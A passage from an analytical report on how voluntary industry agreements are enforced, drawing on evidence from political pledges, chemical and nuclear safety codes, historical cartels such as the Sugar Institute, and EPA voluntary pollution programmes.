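The penalty also helps distinguish candidates who expect to keep the pledge from those who don't. Suppose one candidate expects outside groups to spend $4 million on ads for her whatever she signs, while another expects them to stay away if asked. Breaking a pledge with no penalty would only embarrass the first candidate. Under the 50% clause she would owe $2 million, so she has a strong reason not to sign. The second expects to owe nothing. Accepting the clause is therefore stronger evidence that a candidate expects outside groups to stay away, and her rival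 can comply with more confidence. This would make the penalty useful even if it never changed what candidates did after signing.

Self-selection among candidates can't fully explain the outside groups' restraint, because the groups didn't choose to sign. The League of Conservation Voters had spent about $2 million attacking Brown before January 2012 and then stopped advertising. Rethink Brown, a union-backed group set up for this race, was left to publish material online and talk to reporters. The joint agreement probably changed what these groups did, since the race stayed close and they still wanted to influence it. The penalty's contribution is less clear, because the candidates had also publicly asked the groups to stay out, and some might have done so without a penalty.

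A friendly group can easily ignore a one-sided promise that carries no penalty. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, pledged in 2026 to refuse all super PAC money. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Abdul El-Sayed has refused super PAC funding* (2026), a super PAC said it would spend on his behalf anyway. It had already helped two New York candidates who campaigned against such spending. Both won even though their opponents called them hypocrites, and no clause took money from their campaigns. Unlike the People's Pledge, El-Sayed's promise had neither a penalty nor a matching promise from his opponent, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated in this case.

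A joint pledge without a payment clause would be a better test. In November 2026 the Democratic National Committee announced a pledge on fair campaign practices for its 2028 presidential primaries. Greenwood (2026), in *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs*, questions how much it will restrict super PACs. Our Revolution, a grassroots organisation, has volunteered to act as a kind of referee. It promises to track publicly which candidates speak out when super PACs spend on their behalf and which stay silent (Common Dreams, *Our Revolution Welcomes DNC Dark Money Pledge*, 2026). A candidate could satisfy Our Revolution by condemning an ad that is still winning her votes, whereas the People's Pledge would also have required her to pay a penalty.

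## Have competing firms kept the safety codes their industries wrote?

A company can suffer when a competitor is disgraced, unlike a political candidate, who usually gains from an opponent's disgrace. In 1984 a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Lenox notes that shares in other chemical companies also lost value, although those companies had nothing to do with the plant.

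Dow Canada had measured the same problem in the early 1980s. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that people living within six kilometres of a Dow plant had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by what they thought of the chemical industry. A spotless record at its own plants therefore did little for Dow's reputation.

Shared reputation gives firms a reason to police each other. Suppose an accident costs the firm responsible $100 million and each of its nine competitors $30 million. A safety system that costs $2 million and cuts the risk by one percentage point saves the firm only $1 million on average, so the firm won't buy it. But it saves the competitors another $2.7 million combined, so they would gain by making the firm install it.

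Each of the nine would still prefer the others to do the policing. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, expected the largest companies to take the lead anyway, because a firm the size of DuPont bears so much of the damage to the industry's reputation. Such a firm might even give its pollution-control technology to a dirtier competitor.

### What the chemical companies promised

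Canada's chemical producers wrote a one-page statement of principles in 1979. Several refused to sign because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold them to it after an accident. After the Bhopal disaster, their association made signing a condition of membership. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, adopted its own version of the code, Responsible Care, in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

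The American code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety, transport and relations with neighbours. It specified what firms had to set up, but not the results they had to achieve. Members had to reduce their waste continually, for example, but each chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

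Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, adds that firms at first had no deadline for putting the code into practice, and that only a consultant saw how each firm was doing. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the code, but it never did.

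The association had reasons to be lenient, since it depended on its members' dues and antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on each other. It also hoped embarrassment would be enough. Members gathered at thousands of meetings and other events a year, where a chief executive with a poor record might have to face his peers and firms that had done well could explain how they had cut their waste.

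Many economists expected voluntary safety codes to fail. After an accident, even a careless member can point to the code and say it was following accepted practice. A firm that joins for this protection may feel less pressure to improve its practices than before.

### Members and non-members

King and Lenox tested the two predictions on 3,606 American chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the plants.

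The pollution figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants must report their toxic emissions. Some of the 246 chemicals studied are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

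Large plants also pollute more than small ones, and making synthetic fibres is dirtier than bottling industrial gases. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each narrow branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

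In 1990, members were larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than non-members. They also came from dirtier branches of the industry and polluted more than expected for their size and branch. This pattern fits adverse selection, but dirty firms might also have joined to improve, since they had the most to learn from cleaner ones.

Members did not improve faster, as they should have if this were true. Between 1990 and 1996 they fell behind comparable non-members by about 0.045 standard deviations a year, a small but statistically significant difference. When King and Lenox instead used a method that relies on firms that joined or left during the period, the difference was no longer significant. Few firms joined or left, so this second result is weak evidence either way.

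King and Lenox acknowledge that members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. They caution that they measured only toxic emissions, while the code covered much more.

### Comparing similar plants

King and Lenox could not fully separate the code's effect from differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to do so with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the raw data, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among non-members. But members' plants differed from the others in size, type and how much of their pollution federal rules already required them to cut.

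Adjusting for these differences was not enough, because firms may also join for unmeasured reasons. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore used conditions at a firm's other plants, which could make the firm more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has fewer additional cuts to make if it joins Responsible Care. If it does join, its Louisiana plant comes under the code for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

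Using this method, they found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the code. In several of their analyses, toxic air pollution per employee at members' plants rose by 7–9% relative to the others, which is more than the average plant's yearly reduction. In a later version with 3,278 plants, the average increase in toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version showed a reduction.

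The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread from New Jersey to Louisiana. If it did, the analysis would probably overstate the code's benefit by counting cuts that Dow would have made without it, so this error can't easily explain the poor result.

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that the code reduced such accidents at members' plants by 69%, from 4.31 to 1.32 a year per 100 plants.

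That estimate deserves some scepticism. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. For the code to have prevented as many accidents as estimated, members' plants must have been almost four times as dangerous as the others without it. Members did run more hazardous plants, but a fourfold difference seems large. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents.

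The code may still have done more for safety than for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a firm can prevent many accidents cheaply once its managers pay attention, because workers want a safe plant too, and that fewer accidents lower its insurance and liability costs. Cutting emissions often requires expensive new equipment, and the firm may get little in return if the law doesn't regulate the chemical. On this account, the code improved safety mostly by reminding managers to do what was already close to being in their firm's interest.

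### Did the code improve the whole industry?

Defenders of Responsible Care can reply that these comparisons miss much of its effect. If a code cuts emissions by 10% at members' plants and by 10% at everyone else's, a comparison of the two groups will show no effect. The code could plausibly have affected outsiders, because it required members to check the environmental practices of their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary. Campaigners might also have started asking why other firms had not joined.

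The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the years that King and Lenox studied, and firms improved faster after 1989 than before. That seems to support this reply, but King and Lenox found that non-members sped up more than members. Allowing for differences such as size, the average non-member's yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by only about two.

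So the code's defenders would have to argue that it changed the behaviour of non-members much more than that of members. King and Lenox suggest this could have happened if the code protected its members from criticism and turned attention to other firms. In that case, the code would not have done much to improve its members, which was its purpose. There are also simpler explanations, since companies had only recently begun to publish their emissions and federal rules on hazardous air pollutants were forcing many plants to install new equipment.

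The test isn't conclusive, because the register began in 1987 and gives only a short record of how fast firms were improving before the code. The test also doesn't compare chemical companies with companies in other industries. If chemical companies had started to improve faster in 1990 while, say, metal and paper companies had not, the defenders would have a much stronger case.

The evidence is better on the transport and handling of chemicals. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized members that varied greatly in how seriously they took the code. Some wrote down what they already did, while in others senior managers oversaw the work and spent a lot of money on it. But all 16 had begun to audit the companies that carried their chemicals, and several had dropped distributors that fell short.

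A firm can impose rules on its business partners more easily than on itself. The partner pays most of the cost of complying, and the firm can punish a breach by taking its business elsewhere.

### Codes that expel members

American chemical distributors soon grew tired of these audits, since every manufacturer had its own. In 1991 their association created the Responsible Distribution Process, a code it enforced far more strictly than the manufacturers enforced theirs. Members had to submit a self-assessment by July 1992, and the association suspended several that missed the deadline. All of them later met the requirements and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three firms that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After voting in 1998 to require independent inspections of members' sites, it expelled nine more that refused.

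The association expelled these firms for refusing inspection, which is much easier to prove than poor performance. A firm that failed an inspection had a year to correct the problem and then paid for another inspection. The association also kept the names of expelled firms secret, so expulsion probably damaged their reputations less than it could have.

Like the payment clause in the People's Pledge, the threat of expulsion can affect who joins. Suppose membership is worth $4 million in goodwill to a dirty firm, but keeping the code would cost it $6 million. The firm joins if nobody checks compliance, but stays out if the association reliably expels firms that don't comply.

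Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes to test whether expulsion keeps out firms that want to join only for the reputation. If it does, members of codes that use expulsion should be cleaner, relative to their own industry, than members of codes that don't. Lenox, drawing on this research and his work with King, concludes that such programmes are only as effective as their explicit sanctions.

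A comparison of so few codes can't rule out other explanations. Besides differing from the manufacturers in their willingness to expel members, the distributors depended on large suppliers that could stop dealing with them. Their association may have been strict because those suppliers would otherwise have done the inspections themselves. Keeping dirty firms out also doesn't make them cleaner, so a code can have excellent members without reducing the industry's total pollution.

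### Outside auditors

The manufacturers gradually tightened their code. In 1996 they gave members until the end of 1999 to put all its practices in place, and began to report the names of slow members to a board committee. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and share the ranking with all of them but not with the public.

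Outside checks came more slowly. From 1994 a member could invite a team of industry managers and local residents to review its procedures, but by July 2000 only about half had done so. Reviewed companies owned the reports and decided who could read them. In 2002 the association announced a new version of the code that, according to Quality Digest, required independent certification of both headquarters and plants. Certification became compulsory in 2005.

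King partly credits his own research for these reforms. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, he writes that the industry resisted his findings at first but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline firms that didn't comply. He suggests the changes helped, because members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. He also reports evidence that the code raised chemical companies' share prices by making the public less worried about the industry.

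Studies of plants' emissions and accidents are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

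Certification may have improved safety even if a study finds no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so even a large study can miss a moderate improvement. Some firms may also have prepared for certification as soon as the association announced it in 2002. A study that treats 2005 as the starting point would count their early progress as happening before certification.

But certification might achieve little, because an auditor can certify a firm's procedures without measuring its results. Nash gives the example of unloading hazardous chemicals from a truck. A review of management systems would confirm that a distributor had written instructions for the job, but not that workers followed them. Several large manufacturers found this inadequate and negotiated a separate inspection of what happened on site, although most of them did not have to provide such good evidence about themselves.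 A group of 18 manufacturers paid for the inspection.

Canada's version of the code introduced outside verification in 1994, more than a decade before such verification became compulsory in the United States. The Canadian association also asked one member to leave for failing to consult the public. Between 1992 and 1999, its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% while increasing their output.

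Moffet and colleagues don't attribute all of this to the code, since new laws and government programmes were pushing in the same direction. They report that members and outsiders believed the code had made every firm cut its emissions, not just a few leaders. That belief is hard to test because the association's members had more than 90% of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity, which leaves very few other Canadian firms to compare them with.

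### The nuclear industry

American nuclear power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against every company. According to King and Lenox, Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

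The chemical companies also shared a reputation, so that can't by itself explain why the nuclear code did better. King and Lenox mention that there were far fewer nuclear companies, which made it easier for them to watch one another, and that government regulation limited competition between them. A nuclear company that spent heavily on safety therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper competitor. In prisoner's dilemma terms, both the reward for cheating and the danger of complying alone were smaller.

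The third difference was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that could close a plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice shown the commission one of its own assessments of a member's plant. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one of the cases it ordered a shutdown. This let the industry use a very severe penalty without firms having to impose it on a competitor themselves, which antitrust law might well have prevented.

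Two disclosures in about twenty years could mean that companies usually fixed their problems before the institute had to report them, or that the institute was reluctant to report its own members. Either way, the arrangement combined inspectors who understood the plants with an outsider who had the power to act. King and Lenox think a voluntary code may need informed outsiders of this sort, though they suggest independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups might sometimes fill this role.

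The two industries also cared about slightly different things. A nuclear company protects its reputation mainly by avoiding accidents, since everybody will hear about one. Toxic emissions are much less noticeable, so a chemical company can protect its reputation either by reducing them or by persuading people to worry less. King and Lenox note that a trade association can help its members just by changing what the public believes, unlike a fishermen's union, whose members will go hungry if the fish run out.

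The evidence that the nuclear code worked is weaker in one respect than the evidence that the chemical code did not. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries, it is common for almost every firm to join a code at the same time. When that happens, there are no similar firms outside the code for comparison. The commission was also regulating the same plants throughout, so it would be unclear how much of even a large improvement in safety was due to the institute.

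## How do price-fixing firms police agreements no court will enforce?

A cartel is a group of rival firms that agree to keep prices high or divide a market. Its members face the same temptation to cheat as companies that sign a safety code, and they cannot sue a member that cheats. Nearly all cartel agreements are now illegal in the United States and the European Union, and even where cartels were legal, their members generally assumed that no court would enforce the agreement.

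Although cartels are secret, they have left surprisingly good records. Prosecutors can demand letters and question executives, and some of this evidence becomes public if a case goes to trial, so researchers can sometimes see how members caught a cheat and how they responded.

### How long cartels last and what ends them

After George Stigler wrote about secret price cuts in 1964, many other economists expected such cuts to destroy any cartel. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the evidence and found that the typical cartel lasted five or six years. The average ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the large samples it compared. For comparison, the paper cites a finding that 61.5% of firms entering American industries left within five years.

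Cartel durations vary widely around these averages. Producers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, began fixing prices in January 1990 and had stopped by November because a major producer refused to cooperate. Makers of sorbates, a class of food preservatives, ran a cartel from 1979 to 1997. Some industries also got better at colluding with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel in 1894, and their next one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years.

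The table compares what ended two groups of cartels. The first group is 71 international cartels from between the world wars, which Suslow had studied earlier. The second is 50 cartels in 19 industries that researchers have examined in detail.

| Main cause | 71 international cartels | 50 cartels in case studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheating** | 24%, including other disputes | Under 10% |
| **Bargaining over shares and terms** | Counted with cheating | About a quarter |
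| **Entry by outsiders** | 16% | Just over a third |
| **War and other outside shocks** | 42% | 15% |
| **Prosecution or other legal action** | 18% | Just over 10% |

Cheating by itself ended only three of the cartels in the case studies. More often, members fell out openly over their shares, as they might when one builds a new factory and wants a larger share. High prices also attracted outsiders, who could sell just below the cartel's price without restricting their own output.

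Cheating could still be the greater danger. The cartels that lasted had usually invested heavily in preventing it, which may explain why it did them little damage. Seven of the 19 industries set up a joint agency to sell for all the members, which left them little chance to offer their own discounts. Some European cartels sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss company that returned only the totals.

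### Paying for a breach

The makers of citric acid, who fixed prices from 1991 to 1995, had a cheaper way to enforce their sales quotas than a price war. They shared their sales figures every month. A company that sold more than its quota in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its own.

Suppose citric acid costs $600 a tonne to make and the cartel price is $1,000. A company that sells 100 tonnes over its quota earns an extra $40,000. The next year it has to buy 100 tonnes from the company that sold too little, paying $1,000 a tonne for acid it could have made for $600, so the $40,000 goes to that company. If the first company discounted to win the extra sales, it ends up worse off than if it had kept to its quota.

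The payment corrects for extra sales whether they came from cheating or from an unexpected change in demand, so nobody needs to prove that the company meant to cheat. But the scheme needs accurate sales figures, because a company that hides its extra sales keeps the profit from them.

Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that international cartels with a compensation scheme were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to do so. Retaliation may be more a symptom of instability than a cause, since cartels with more cheating have more to retaliate against.

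Cartels that adopt compensation schemes may also differ from other cartels in other ways. In a working paper on 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered, Zhou tried to correct for this using language differences between member firms, which presumably make such schemes harder to run. In the simple comparison, cartels that exchanged information and made transfers between members did not last significantly longer. After the correction, the evidence suggested that these practices did help cartels last longer.

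Market interest rates had little effect on how long cartels lasted, but Levenstein and Suslow report that members' financial weakness was an important predictor of a break-up, as repeated-game theory would suggest. The signatory most likely to break a code may therefore be the one running out of money, even if it signed in good faith.

### A code of ethics for sugar

American sugar refiners had far more capacity than they needed in 1927, and many were competing through secret discounts. The U.S. Supreme Court later noted that at least 30% of the sugar they sold that year carried such discounts, although five refiners never gave any. Fourteen of the fifteen cane sugar refiners then formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute, and adopted a Code of Ethics. The fifteenth, California and Hawaiian (C&H), joined in 1929.

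The code required each refiner to announce its prices and terms publicly and to keep to them until it publicly changed them. It did not fix prices or quotas, so a refiner could cut its price whenever it liked. But buyers usually ordered a month's sugar at a time, and when one refiner openly cut its price, they waited for the others to match it, which often took only minutes. A refiner could therefore win customers from a rival only by offering secret discounts.

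Refiners could hide a discount in almost any term of sale. Some shipped good sugar to a favoured customer and billed it as water-damaged. A broker who also ran a warehouse could store a customer's sugar cheaply, and the refiner could repay him with extra business. The Institute therefore demanded details of every sale of damaged sugar and told refiners not to use brokers who also stored sugar. It also refused to let large buyers in Buffalo take delivery by barge, which suited them better, because it feared that refiners would hide discounts in those deliveries. The refiners gave up savings to make compliance easier to check.

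Genesove and Mullin (2001) calculate in *Rules, Communication and Collusion* that the refiners' margin over their variable costs rose from 14 cents per hundred pounds of sugar in 1927 to 40 cents in 1928. The true increase was probably larger, because these figures use list prices, which leave out the secret discounts of 1927. The margin was 56 cents in 1934 and still 41 cents in 1940, four years after the Supreme Court ruled against the Sugar Institute and its members dissolved it. Perhaps the refiners had learned to keep prices high without the Institute. But a 1934 law had also restricted imports, so the Institute's effect on margins in later years is hard to judge.

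### Who cheated?

Much of what researchers know about the Institute comes from Louis Placé, vice-president of McCahan, a mid-sized refinery in Philadelphia. Between January 1929 and mid-1930 he wrote more than 500 pages of notes on the Institute's meetings for about six colleagues. He wrote candidly enough to show that the president of American, the largest refiner, lied under oath.

Every week the refiners reported their production and deliveries to the Institute's staff, who replaced each company's name with a code letter and circulated only the totals. Sales figures were more sensitive. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin 1999) describes how American, which had about a quarter of the market, refused to report its sales, and several others then stopped reporting theirs. The Institute tried sending the sales totals only to refiners that reported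 their own, but by March 1930 only eight still reported, and two months later only four.

Each time a company left, the pooled total became a poorer guide to the market and revealed more about the companies that remained. The largest firm learns least from pooling data because it can already infer a lot about the market from its own figures. The organizers of a code that depends on shared data may therefore need to win over the largest signatory first.

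The Institute also hired outside investigators to look for hidden discounts. Their independence mattered, since Godchaux, a Louisiana refiner, refused to let an Institute employee back into its offices, calling him biased. Godchaux later withdrew permission for an audit of its stocks because a rival, Colonial, had not undergone the same audit.

Members took their accusations to the Institute's weekly meetings, which worked rather like a court. In March 1929 American accused Federal, another refiner, of giving a secret discount by loading barges free of charge. Federal agreed that it had loaded the barges free but argued that the rules allowed it, because it sold sugar "free on board" and took the words literally. American and others said that the customer had always paid for loading.

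In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show Godchaux selling sugar to Edgar, a Detroit broker who also stored sugar. Placé examined it and decided it was part of Godchaux's bookkeeping. He still suspected that Edgar would sell the sugar, but the Institute told the other refiners there had apparently been an error. The refiners wanted proof before they punished anyone, even if that meant letting a clever cheat escape.

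The meetings also settled smaller questions that the code had left open, such as when a thirty-day contract ended (on the thirtieth day, rather than on the same date the next month). The Institute published its rulings as interpretations of the code, and members cited them in later disputes.

### Small punishments for small breaches

Cheating continued throughout the period Placé recorded. Colonial gave large buyers a rebate of six cents. The Texas City refinery accepted a 42-day contract, and its owner offered to dismiss his three top executives over it. When Arbuckle Brothers' representative admitted selling to a front company for Edgar, a man from National jumped up and threatened to leave the Institute. He then exchanged glances with his colleague and sat down quietly, and Placé concluded that National had done the same.

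Genesove and Mullin found that such breaches rarely led to a price war. The offender usually confessed, made an excuse or blamed a broker, then stopped, and the others did nothing more. If the practice continued, or a refiner broke a rule openly, its rivals typically did the same thing to the same degree. When one refiner charged the lower barge rate for rail shipments, the others cut their rail rates to match. They made broader threats only in the South, where cheating was widespread. In November 1929 C&H threatened to demand the suspension of the whole code in Texas.

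The refiners used graduated retaliation, in which the response grows with the breach. They accepted some cheating so that they would seldom punish an innocent company. In Green and Porter's model, firms instead punish innocent rivals to prevent any cheating. The refiners could be more patient because they could investigate, while the firms in the model see only a low price.

Refiners also had a practical reason for restraint. Brokers earned a commission on every sale, so they had their own motive to offer secret discounts, which a refiner might not know about. It would also have been hard to tell brokers to obey the code one week, ignore it the next and then obey it again.

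Firms can overlook only some breaches before cheating becomes worthwhile. Suppose, as in the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.8, that a firm gains 2 points by cheating, then complies in the next round while the others match its breach once. It loses 3 points in that round, worth 2.4 today, so the others can overlook at most one breach in six. The refiners seem to have been more forgiving than that, which may help explain why cheating never stopped.

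### Changing the rules without abandoning them

Refiners could sometimes depart from a rule if they told the others first. Rivals could then object or prepare a response, and they could tell an open change of policy from an attempt to steal customers. At one meeting, Godchaux's representative praised Savannah, a refiner in Georgia, for explaining its difficulties to the board before announcing new terms.

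Savannah had considered resigning in 1929 because Hershey, a Cuban refiner outside the Institute, was undercutting it. The Institute persuaded Savannah to stay by letting members match Hershey's terms if they named the competitor and the exact area in advance. This competitor clause let Savannah respond to Hershey in one region but still required it to follow the code everywhere else.

Beet sugar producers adopted a code substantially identical to the Sugar Institute's, according to *United States v. Sugar Institute* (1934), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. But foreign refiners remained outside the agreement and took advantage of the higher American prices. Imported refined sugar rose from 2.5% of American consumption in 1927 to almost 15% in 1933, and Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers.

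### How far the lesson carries

The cartels that researchers can study are not a random sample. Prosecutors miss some, and nobody knows whether those are better organised than the ones they find. Researchers who choose their own cases tend to pick industries with long or eventful histories, while many failed attempts leave no record. The Sugar Institute is also unusual, because its founders consulted the Justice Department before they started and it could hire auditors openly. A cartel hiding from prosecutors can't easily do that, although firms that share a safety code can.

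Outsiders may also have more reason to support a safety code than a cartel. A cartel overcharges its customers, so they and prosecutors have good reason to break it up. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, when authorities stepped up their efforts against international ones. A safety code may protect the public, so its members can publish their records and ask outsiders to report breaches. Competition law can still restrict what rivals, including AI developers, tell each other. But a successful cartel raises its members' profits almost at once, while a safety code costs its members money and much of the benefit goes to other people. Members of a safety code will therefore probably spend less on catching cheats than cartel members do.

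Prices are also much easier to measure than safety, yet the refiners needed dozens of rules, weekly meetings and hired investigators to find out what their rivals were really charging for a nearly uniform product. A neglected safety test may produce no invoice, and its effects may not appear for years.

Matching a breach is a poor punishment when the code protects the public. Sugar refiners that copy a rival's six-cent rebate give customers cheaper sugar, but chemical companies that copy a rival's skipped inspection put more people in danger. Requiring the offender to pay the companies that complied, as with the compulsory purchases of citric acid, would penalise it without adding to the risk.

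## Does the threat of a law make firms keep a voluntary code?

Companies that publish a safety or pollution code are often trying to prevent a law by persuading legislators that it isn't needed. Economists call this pre-emption.

If the ten firms in an industry face a pollution law that would cost each of them $10 million and has a 50% chance of passing, each expects to lose $5 million. If all ten adopt a code that costs each of them $2 million and lowers the chance of the law to 20%, each expects to lose $4 million, including the cost of the code. Complying together therefore saves each firm an expected $1 million.

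The code saves firms money only while the threat of a law is serious. If public interest fades, the law might have a 25% chance of passing without the code and a 10% chance with it. Each firm would then expect to lose $2.5 million without the code and $3 million with it, so the firms would do better to abandon the code even though the pollution is as harmful as before.

Even a serious threat leaves each firm with a reason to cheat. Suppose complying costs a firm $2 million and lowers the chance of the law by three percentage points, which saves each of the ten firms $300,000 on average. The firms together save $3 million, more than the cost of complying, but the firm that complies loses money, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Signing without complying is even more tempting if legislators can count signatures but can't see what happens inside the plants.

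A firm's incentives change if legislators would lose faith in the code after a single scandal. One breach would return the chance of the law to 50% and cost the cheat $3 million, more than the $2 million it saved. A firm that trusts the other nine to comply would comply too. But legislators would have to notice the breach and be ready to act on it.

### Why firms might do just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why voluntary restraint can keep a law off the agenda. People who want a law must first pay to organise and lobby for it. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 points to them and the campaign would cost 4. They will campaign if firms do nothing, but if firms voluntarily provide improvements worth slightly more than 6 points, the law would add less than the campaign costs, so they won't campaign. If they are better organised and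 need to spend only 2 points, firms must provide more than 8 to prevent a campaign.

A code that succeeds in this way may stop improving. Once the firms have provided 6 points, further improvement costs them money but does nothing more to prevent a law. The campaigners are no worse off than if they had campaigned for the law and won, because the campaign would have used up the other 4 points. But they would lose out if organising later became easier and, because the industry already had a code, nobody reconsidered the law.

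The model predicts that firms will restrain themselves more where environmental groups are stronger. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation across US states and found, as predicted, that firms released less toxic pollution where the threat was greater. But states with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or a different mix of industries, and state totals can't show which firms made the cuts.

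*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008), a later study of individual manufacturers, found a similar pattern. Innes and Sam estimated that a firm's toxic releases were about 0.3% lower when the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had 1% more members per resident in the states where the firm operated. The estimate controls for firm size, research spending and other factors, but it is significant only at the 10% level.

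Firms can also reduce the threat without improving their conduct. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats the strictness of the threatened law and its chance of passing as results of the political process rather than as fixed. If the ten firms could lower the chance of the law from 50% to 20% by spending $1 million each on lobbying, they would have no use for a $2 million code. The threat therefore gives firms a reason to comply only if compliance is one of the cheaper ways to reduce it.

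### Joining to please the inspectors

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, its first formal programme of voluntary pollution cuts. The programme aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The agency invited more than 10,000 firms, and 1,294 joined. Each had to file a plan, and more than 82% set themselves a specific target. But nobody could enforce the pledges, and *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, an article in the environmental policy magazine *Resources*, notes that firms were free to renege.

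Participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59% between 1990 and 1996, while firms that stayed out cut theirs by 43%. But firms that were going to cut their pollution anyway had an easy reason to join, so the program may not explain all of the difference.

Innes and Sam tried to correct for this. They studied about 320 manufacturers, roughly half of them participants, and first estimated what made a firm likely to join. A firm that had faced an enforcement action over air pollution in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join than a similar firm that hadn't. Firms with more inspections in those years were also more likely to join.

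These firms seem to have hoped for gentler treatment, although the EPA had said joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement. According to Innes and Sam, they were treated more gently anyway. By 1995 participation had lowered a plant's chance of inspection in a given year by about 26%, and its chance of facing an enforcement action by 44%. Joining mostly removed the extra attention these firms had been getting, since inspectors had visited participants' plants more often than others before the programme, and between 1992 and 1995 still visited a slightly larger share of them each year, 30% compared with 28%.

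Innes and Sam credit the programme with reducing participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level. Between 70% and 85% of this reduction came in 1992, the first full year, while inspections did not clearly fall until 1993. This timing fits two explanations. Participants may have made the cheap cuts first and had few left, or they may have lost interest once inspections fell. The second would be a serious flaw in rewarding firms with fewer inspections.

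Innes and Sam's figures show that participants cut their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for the other firms. This contradicts some critics' suspicion that firms joined because they had nearly met the targets already. But it also means that participants may have had more easy cuts left when the programme began.

Other researchers found much smaller effects, or none. Khanna and Damon (1999) put the reduction at less than 19%. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that it disappeared once they accounted for the general decline in emissions. Innes and Sam accounted for that decline in a broader set of manufacturers and still found a large effect. Resources (2007) mentions a study that excluded two chemicals already covered by an international treaty on the ozone layer and found that participation led to higher emissions. The evidence that pressure from regulators made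 firms join is therefore stronger than the evidence that joining made them pollute less.

### Early and late joiners

In 1993 President Clinton promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering limits with tradable permits. Faced with this threat, electricity companies, which were among the largest emitters, offered a voluntary programme called Climate Challenge instead. The Department of Energy openly encouraged their hope of avoiding a law, stating that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

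Each company promised to reduce, avoid or absorb emissions by 2000, chose its own target and reported its progress to the department every year. The department reviewed the reports but did not penalise companies that missed their targets, and companies could leave whenever they liked. By 2000, companies had signed 124 agreements, which covered about 60% of the industry's 1990 emissions.

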